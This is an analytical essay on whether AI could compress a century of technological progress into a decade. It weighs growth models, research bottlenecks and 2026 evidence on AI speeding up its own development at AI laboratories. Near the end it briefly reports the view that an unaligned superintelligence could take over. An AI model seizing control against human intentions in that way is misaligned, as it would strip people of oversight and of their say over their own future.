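Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. Data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012 showed a slight shift the other way, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. A shift towards those goods could raise growth, but his model shows that it couldn't produce a singularity. That would require substitution in production, so he ran six more tests.

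| What a singularity would require | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, with too much uncertainty to say more | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed |
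| Capital growing faster and faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output had slowly fallen since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Passed |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside information technology | No broad acceleration in other industries | Failed |

The last test deals with the objection that statistics miss most of the benefits of digital technology. If firms were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, industries that use computers should appear to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no general sign of this.

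Even the two tests that passed suggest the singularity is far away. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth reaches 20% a year when capital earns about 80% of income. Capital's share was about 40% in 2015, so if it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take about 85 years to reach 80%. He expected information capital to take more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital.

These projections are the weakest part of his argument. He assumed past trends would continue at the same pace, but the theory he was testing predicts that they will speed up. His own simulated economy also grows at a fairly ordinary rate for decades before growth explodes. Productivity growth is therefore good evidence of whether an acceleration has started, but much weaker evidence of whether one will.

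The tests also measure how well past computers replaced labour, but AI that could do whole jobs might change the elasticity. Nordhaus makes a similar point about aircraft, where cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite. He accepts that this would set a singularity apart from steam or electricity.

Newer evidence on the second test is no more favourable to an acceleration. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that across countries and periods, TFP has generally grown by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If TFP starts at 1 and gains 0.0125 every year, its growth rate falls from 1.25% to 1.1% within ten years. On this evidence, even steady exponential growth would be faster than the past trend. However, the evidence comes from economies where people did nearly all the research,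 so it can't show what would happen if AI did most of it.

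## What could slow progress when research labour is abundant

The case for a century of technological progress in a decade assumes that AI can replace human researchers in all their work. If AI can do only some of their tasks, the remaining tasks limit how much research speeds up. In Moorhouse's example, AI does a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, but the researcher becomes only about 25% faster overall.

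The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

Here *p* is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

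Once AI is fast, making it even faster hardly helps, but widening the range of tasks it can do helps a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that achieving a century's worth of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about a thousandfold. If the number of human researchers stayed fixed, AI would have to take over 99.9% of their work, even if it did its part instantly. The share left to people would have to halve every year for ten years.

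*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a similar race in its model of AI research. As technology improves, each chip does more research and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If that share shrinks too slowly, the pace of research eventually depends on how fast people can do those tasks.

### Essential tasks that improve slowly

The same limit applies to whole economies. People spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever becomes cheap, as they have with food, so growth comes to depend on services that improve slowly, such as teaching. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

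Aghion, Jones and Jones use this idea to model automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Output requires many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another, so the slowest-improving tasks limit total output. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. This may be why two centuries of automation haven't caused explosive growth.

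The history of computing is good evidence that one input can improve enormously without transforming the economy. The Colossus computer of 1943 did about 500,000 operations a second, and a leading supercomputer of 2016 did about 180 billion times as many, but economic growth didn't accelerate. Charles Jones similarly points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. These comparisons are weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly every job, because human labour was one of the inputs that stayed scarce as computers improved.

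Aghion and colleagues apply the same model to research. If AI does a fixed share of research tasks, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, technological progress eventually tracks the number of human researchers. A one-time increase in automation makes each researcher more effective, but growth accelerates without limit only if AI takes over every task.

They also describe how incentives could limit innovation. Suppose each invention needs a first step that AI can do and a second that only people can do. If AI makes the first step nearly instant, new inventions displace old ones so quickly that nobody can profit from the human step. Firms then stop paying for that step, and innovation tapers off. Public funding or prizes could presumably keep it going.

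### How easily one input replaces another

These results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used to test for a coming singularity. In research, the main question is how well additional thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories, equipment and experiments. The scarce input eventually sets a ceiling on research output if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is 1 or higher.

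In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research and physical inputs 0.3, based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two. If physical inputs don't grow, a tenfold faster pace takes 3.7 times as much thinking as it would if thinking were the only input, and thinking has to grow by 57% a year instead of 40% to maintain that pace. After a decade, the thinking required is about 7,400 times today's level instead of about 620 times, which is why they use a round figure of 10,000.

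Other elasticities give very different results. The table keeps their weights and holds physical inputs fixed for the decade. The last column applies their idea production function to the conservative scenario, in which the amount of thinking grows fivefold a year. That scenario gave about 280 years of progress when physical inputs were not needed.

| Elasticity | Research effort after a 1,000-fold rise in thinking | After a ten-million-fold rise | Years of progress in the decade |
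|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 2,600 | 109 |
| 1 | 126 | 79,000 | 171 |
| 2 | 503 | 4.9 million | 261 |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 0.5, ten million times as much thinking achieves no more than a thousand times as much. But an elasticity slightly below 1 is compatible with a century of progress in a decade. At 0.9, research effort can rise to about 50,000 times today's level, and the scenario doesn't get near that ceiling in ten years. To refute the claim, one would therefore have to show that thinking and experiments are strong complements, with an elasticity well below 1, and not just that the elasticity is below 1.

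With an elasticity of exactly 1, growth can explode while people still do some of the work. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, this happens when machines do half of the tasks in both production and research. (The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in their published proof.) The example assumes that ideas get harder to find fairly slowly. At the much faster rate that Bloom and colleagues measured, machines would have to do about three-quarters of the tasks in both.

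### If progress depends on the logarithm of effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation assumes that each doubling of research effort speeds progress up by the same percentage, however large the effort already is. In a footnote MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable equation, which they credit to Trammell:

growth rate of *A* = θ × ln(*S*)

*A* and *S* are technology and research effort, as before, and θ is a constant. Here each doubling of effort adds the same number of percentage points to growth, so the proportional gain shrinks. The reasoning is that extra researchers first take on the work that many people can do at the same time, until additional researchers can do little except wait for experiments that must run one after another.

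To match the main equation at today's level of effort, a 1% rise in *S* has to raise the growth rate by 0.75% of itself. This requires ln(*S*) to be 4/3 today. If technology now grows by 1.5% a year, θ is 0.015 × 3/4, or 0.01125. A ten-million-fold rise in effort adds 16.1 to the logarithm:

0.01125 × (1.33 + 16.1) = 19.6% a year

Under this equation, ten million times as much research effort produces progress at about 13 times today's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" at this point, especially since the equation does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

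The case looks worse when progress is added up over the whole decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, growth reaches 19.6% only at the end, and the ten years contain about 70 years of progress. Accounting for the difficulty of finding ideas, with β at 2.4 as before, reduces this to about 35 years. In the aggressive scenario, where effort grows 25-fold a year, the decade contains 131 years of progress without this difficulty and 48 with it.

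The logarithmic equation can't be right for the past, though. It gives zero growth when research effort is about a quarter of today's level. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the United States grew by 4.3% a year. At that rate, the country would have passed that level only 31 years ago, when its economy was growing. The equation could still be a fair guess about much higher levels of effort. The historical record covers only a 23-fold rise, so nobody has tested either equation near a ten-million-fold one.

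### Experiments, trials, equipment and energy

Clinical trials are the clearest example of work that more thinking can't speed up. Suppose a new drug needs four years of design and six years of trials. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to six. Companies could test a thousand drugs at once, so many new medicines might arrive in year six. But if researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug, the second won't be ready until year twelve, however many AI systems work on it.

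Official procedures add to the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American regulator met to discuss the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced. One possible reason is a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government could shorten that delay, but not the time a slow disease takes to develop in trial patients.

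Research also needs energy, as well as laboratories, instruments and pilot plants, which take time to build. Some of these inputs face physical limits. Aghion and colleagues note, for example, that the laws of thermodynamics cap the efficiency of power stations that run on heat. This limits how much electricity a given amount of fuel can yield, but people can still build more power stations or use other sources. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would multiply energy use a hundredfold. Energy is therefore more likely to slow progress because new supply takes years to build than because of an absolute shortage.

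MacAskill and Moorhouse have three main replies to the concern about physical limits. First, they treat overall progress as an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine it. This reply is weaker for economic output, because a field's share of output shrinks as its products become cheaper (the Baumol effect). It also doesn't help where fields depend on each other. For example, a theory of new battery materials is of limited use until someone has made and tested the materials.

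They also expect AI to get far more out of each experiment. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the best ones and analysing the results. AI could also search old data for findings people had missed, or replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, is a strong example. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to determine as many structures as it predicted in one. But laboratory work still reveals details important for drugs that AlphaFold doesn't provide, and its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. A field without such measurements would have to collect them first.

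Their last reply is that physical inputs wouldn't stay fixed. People whose desk work AI had taken over could run experiments under its direction, and robots could join them later. This growth would be helpful but not essential if the elasticity were 1 or just below. At 0.5, the supply of laboratories, equipment and people to run them would have to grow by about 90% a year, or more than 600-fold over the decade, to produce a century of progress. Binder calculates that even an economy run entirely by robots could grow only slightly faster, doubling each year at most, and he expects growth to be much slower at first. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, rapid technological progress probably can't come before rapid industrial growth.

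### Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will become vastly more intelligent at an accelerating rate. He distinguishes this hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he finds highly contentious but worth serious consideration. The idea that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade is one such claim, because it requires only a large, temporary speed-up, but most of his reasons are relevant to it too.

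- The hypothesis is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can be sped up and the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.
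- Growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

The last reason depends on the choice of scale. The chess ratings are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds.

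The bottleneck argument is stronger, and it provides a test of the replies above. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of all research instant from the start of the decade, while the other tenth takes as long as ever. Research becomes ten times faster, but ideas also get harder to find much faster, so the decade yields less than a century of progress in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation. It gives only 36 years of progress if faster research leads to as much duplication as extra researchers would, and 50 years if it leads to none.

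Averaging progress across fields doesn't help here, because the slow tenth is part of every project. If better experiments and more equipment cut the slow part by two-thirds, research would be 30 times faster, and the decade would contain 57 to 81 years of progress. For it to contain a century of progress, the slow part would have to shrink to between 0.5% and 2% of the original work. Thorstad is right that partial automation wouldn't be enough for that. But the nine-tenths figure is only an illustration, and he doesn't try to measure how much of research is hard to speed up.

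### Computing power as a limit on AI research

AI research should be among the easiest kinds of research to speed up, because its experiments run on computers. But researchers still need chips to train and test models and find out which ideas work. If chips and thinking are strong complements, the software feedback loop would soon stall, because it is supposed to run without any new chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and research staff from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes. The first estimate was 2.58, which would leave the feedback loop plausible.

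But frontier models also grew, and testing an idea on a larger model takes more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of raw computing power, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. The two estimates lie beyond opposite ends of the table of elasticities above, so they hardly narrow the range.

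The data are also limited to 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The estimates could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI, in which experiments used 90% of the company's research and development computing power in 2024 and the final training of models used only 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. If the 90% is roughly right, a company couldn't run many more experiments just by taking computing power away from final training runs.

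Cunningham and colleagues leave the elasticity open and ask how much more productive AI research becomes when AI models improve by one point on Epoch AI's capability index. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived.

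Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. Each point makes research 9% more productive, so the doubling makes it about 50% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency again takes twice as much research effort, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency makes research twice as productive.

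The result depends heavily on that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. If this is correct and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and they think the 9% has been rising.

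The supply of chips isn't fixed either. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this wider loop could relieve the shortage, though more slowly than improvements in software, and they cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and invention, describes a growth model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

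Acceleration could also come in spurts. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. Some of these improvements can only go so far. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast on that chip. If AI perfected everything that was easy to check, further progress would depend on harder problems, such as finding a better model design. Researchers may have to train a large model to learn whether a new design works.

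## Is technological change already speeding up?

A speed-up should appear first in AI research, because AI systems can already write most of the code and run many of the experiments. The evidence available by November 2026 fits this. Models at one leading laboratory have been improving almost twice as fast as before, and AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The effects on products are smaller, and those on economic output are smaller still. AI has greatly increased the amount of code people write but has raised the number of finished programs much less, and national productivity statistics don't yet show an acceleration that began with AI.

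### How much AI research AI does

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of research work as a whole. The index runs from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 4, Claude "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that work at this level rose from less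 than 1% in February to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that no standard method exists for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

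Even an accurate index wouldn't measure how fast research is going. Suppose the index measures shares of working time, and Claude instantly does the 26% of the work it leads. Research would be 1.35 times as fast if AI saved no time on anything else, but 2.4 times as fast if AI also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborates with people.

OpenAI's figures are self-reported too. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its staff until June. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. But running time doesn't measure how much the agents accomplished, because it includes hours in which they made no progress.

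OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. In August, researchers ran a record number of experiments per person, though they also had much more computing power than a year earlier. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures might suggest. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam judged that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat.

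Staff surveys are weaker evidence than either company's records. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little information about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research showing that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Survey estimates also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and an Anthropic survey in which the figure was about four times.

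### Are the models improving faster?

In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might have begun, but that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump in capabilities, especially on tasks where an AI must work through many steps alone. However, Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute could explain the jump.

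METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question inside the company, with access to confidential research, staff interviews and test results for unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the models' benchmark performance had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, Todd's main alternative explanation, was not the reason. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain.

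Anthropic's own statements seem more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed. In the safety document published with a new model in September, Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

These statements are compatible with METR's result. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would have risen to 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 divided by 1.18). The figure would be higher if AI was already helping before October 2025. Either way, the speedup is far smaller than the growth in code. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

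In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also accepted that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. The company withheld what was driving the speed-up because this was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster too. METR's study is still the best evidence that AI is accelerating its own development, since outsiders reached the conclusions independently. However, nobody else can yet test the 80% estimate.

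The study also covers only one company. A company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, even if the industry's best model improves no faster than before. Benchmark scores can also rise faster than usefulness. In a report of 17 November 2026, listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

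METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. But METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that could slow progress over the next year.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, using the Anthropic survey, that each point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research 9% more productive, less than the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. When Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, estimates of how much AI helped engineers varied but were not clearly above zero. (An influential experiment published that July found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.) After the launch, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, by which time its engineers were reporting a fourfold productivity gain. That works out to 4^(1/16) ≈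 1.09, or a 9% gain per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If AI makes research about 1.6 times as productive, in line with METR's findings, the gain is only 3% per point. The loop would fall short of even the 7% threshold implied by the highest estimate of algorithmic progress.

But the gain per point may have risen recently. If the whole 1.6-fold gain had come with the last five points, it would be about 10% a point, which is above the lower threshold. The gain from one model to the next therefore matters more than the average. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation the company would have reached the 15% threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much productivity rises as models improve. A company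 could run one by giving similar teams different models.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. In their model, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate if making them 1% better raises the size of subsequent improvements by more than 1%. Suppose it raises them by 1.2%, but also cuts the share of further gains that carries over to broad abilities by 0.3%. The net effect on broad abilities is 0.9%, which is below the 1% needed for them to accelerate too. AI's ability to improve algorithms would then grow faster and faster, while its progress at most other work slowed.

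### Mathematics before laboratory science

Outside AI research, mathematics is one of the fields most likely to speed up early. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds or minutes, so an AI system can attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results without waiting for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to concentrate in fields like this, where AI can check its own work. They imagine AI solving long-standing mathematical puzzles while messier subjects progress slowly.

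On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript and decide whether the result is important. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need about 14 years to assess them all.

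The manuscripts show how quickly AI can produce mathematics, but not how much faster the subject is advancing, which depends on how many of the results are correct, new and useful to other mathematicians. Reviewers may well become the bottleneck. This has already happened with code at Anthropic, where human review became the main constraint once Claude was generating more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

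AI has done less well at research where no program can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can do all the programming for a project and still not produce acceptable research, even in a field where experiments run on computers. Biologists and chemists also need research judgement, and they have to wait for cells to grow or materials to age.

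### From code to products

The software industry shows more clearly how extra work turns into output, because researchers can count each stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026).

The formula for partial speed-ups in the previous section helps to explain the gap. Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and left every other part of the work unchanged. A 30% rise in releases would then mean that coding had been about 36% of the work of producing a release, with the rest going on design, testing, review and so on. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. (This treats the highest estimate of extra activity as if it were a gain in speed, so it is only a rough guide.)

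Downloads also depend on demand. People have limited time to use software, so new programs take some of their users from existing ones. Download counts don't capture all the benefit of new software either, because a program that a company builds for its own use may save money without anyone downloading it.

Most American firms don't use AI yet. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites Census figures showing that the share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, the share would take nearly five more years to reach half, though the spread of a technology often speeds up for a while once it is established.

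Adoption also doesn't guarantee results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had affected neither productivity nor employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. The period they looked back on began before coding agents were available, so their responses may reflect little of the newest systems' effects.

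### What national productivity figures show

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is unusually fast, but one quarter is little evidence of a trend, and growth over longer periods has been steadier.

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
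| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026, first estimate | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026, revised | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6 |

Productivity growth sped up too early for generative AI to explain all of the increase. The current business cycle started about three years before ChatGPT came out, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 2.1% growth for the latest year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is no higher than the average since 2019. If AI has added to growth recently, something else must have reduced it by about as much.

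A modest contribution from AI would be hard to see, because the gain executives expect is smaller than the 0.7-percentage-point revision to the second-quarter figure. Labour productivity is also a less direct measure of technological progress than TFP, since it rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker.

Output rose 3.7% in the third quarter, while hours worked rose only 0.1%. Firms may be hiring less because AI does more of the work, but they may also be hesitating to hire for other reasons. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that weak hiring may even be holding productivity back.

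Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Models in which AI replaces labour predict a fall like this, but a continuation of earlier trends would also produce one. Nordhaus found that capital's share rose from 2000, long before generative AI existed. The productivity statistics are therefore consistent with a small effect from AI or none, but they rule out a large acceleration of the whole economy so far.

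### Results that would separate the three views

All three views are consistent with this pattern. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade only after AI matches human researchers, and the models of explosive growth require AI that can do nearly all jobs. Neither kind of AI exists yet, so ordinary productivity growth in 2026 isn't evidence against either view. The pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account most directly, because they predicted delays between better models, useful products and changes in how firms work. But these delays would look much the same in 2026 whether they last five years or fifty. Evidence about how quickly the delays are shrinking would be more informative.

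Repeating METR's study would be a good test of the feedback from AI to AI research. If Anthropic's models were improving five times as fast in 2028 as they did before October 2025, without faster growth in computing power, that would suggest the feedback was getting stronger. If the figure were still about two, AI would look more like a tool that gave researchers a one-time boost. Other companies would need to allow similar studies and reveal how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI. Cunningham and colleagues list that division among the biggest gaps in the data.

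A century of progress in a decade also requires AI to speed up fields where computers can't check the answers. By 2030, independent laboratories could count the AI-designed materials they had made and confirmed to work as predicted, and compare the pace with how quickly researchers found such materials before. If confirmed discoveries were arriving several times as fast, the case for a broad acceleration would be much stronger. Rapid progress only in mathematics and software would fit the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

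A useful sign of explosive growth would be AI passing tests like Epoch AI's in many occupations, at a lower cost than human workers. If AI had been able to do most office jobs for three years and national productivity was still growing by about 2% a year, that would be evidence against a quick jump in growth. Supporters could reply that physical work remained a bottleneck, but this would be harder to defend if capable robots were also cheap and widely available. On the other hand, if the annual output of robots began to double every year instead of every three years, the economy would be starting to remove the bottleneck.

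Software is the best early test of whether change has to take decades, because it has few regulators and its workers were among the first to use AI heavily. If releases and useful products caught up with coding activity by 2029, the industry would have reorganised within about four years of the arrival of coding agents. If they still lagged as far behind in 2030, despite much better models, it would be hard to argue that hospitals and courts were about to change quickly.

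Economists could also compare industries, as David and Wright did for electric motors, to see whether AI was causing a rise in national productivity. They would need to measure how much of each industry's work AI performed, not just how many firms had tried it. If TFP growth rose by three percentage points in the industries that relied on AI most and hardly changed elsewhere, AI would be a likely cause, even if the national average had risen by only half a point.

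## How the speed of change is used to argue for governance

National statistics don't show a tenfold speed-up, but many people who expect one think governments should act before the statistics change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke starts coming under the kitchen door.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will make technology advance much faster, while human thinking and institutions will speed up far less. It also argues that some of the decisions new technology forces on people will be hard to reverse. People usually learn to manage a technology by seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. According to the paper, there won't be time for that, so people have to prepare before the speed-up begins.

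This conclusion depends on three further conditions, and much of the disagreement over policy is about them. People have to know enough about the coming problems to do something useful about them. They need a reason not to leave the work until more capable AI can help. And the preparation has to be worth doing even though the speed-up may never happen.

### A missile crisis of 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century squeezed into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts around seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, has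 less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations. He later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

If everything sped up equally, including thought, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up and people don't. The effect is the same as if technology kept its old pace and people slowed down. In another version of their thought experiment, the century takes its normal hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

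The 31-hour crisis may exaggerate how little time leaders would have. Faster technology could make dangerous confrontations more frequent without necessarily making each one shorter. The real crisis took 13 days partly because leaders had to consult advisers and exchange messages. If those steps still took as long, a similar crisis might still last about 13 days, but the same officials could face ten times as many in a decade.

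The harm from faster technological change depends on how much spare capacity institutions have. Suppose new technologies require one major law a year, and a legislature can pass two. The legislature can barely keep up if technology advances twice as fast, but if it advances ten times as fast, the legislature falls eight laws further behind every year.

AI could also speed up the research and drafting behind each law, but negotiation and votes would limit the gain, much as slow experiments limit research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help a lot, but think human brains and official timetables will still limit how fast people can make good decisions.

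### Which problems can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, think the only preparation that matters is aligning it, which means making sure it does what people intend. They argue that if it doesn't share human aims, it will take over and other preparations will have been useless. If it is aligned, they think it can solve the remaining problems better than we can.

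MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They argue that if AI will soon transform drug discovery, extra spending on searching for drugs by hand matters only until it does. They would mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and on technology for altering people's preferences, because they expect both to arrive late.

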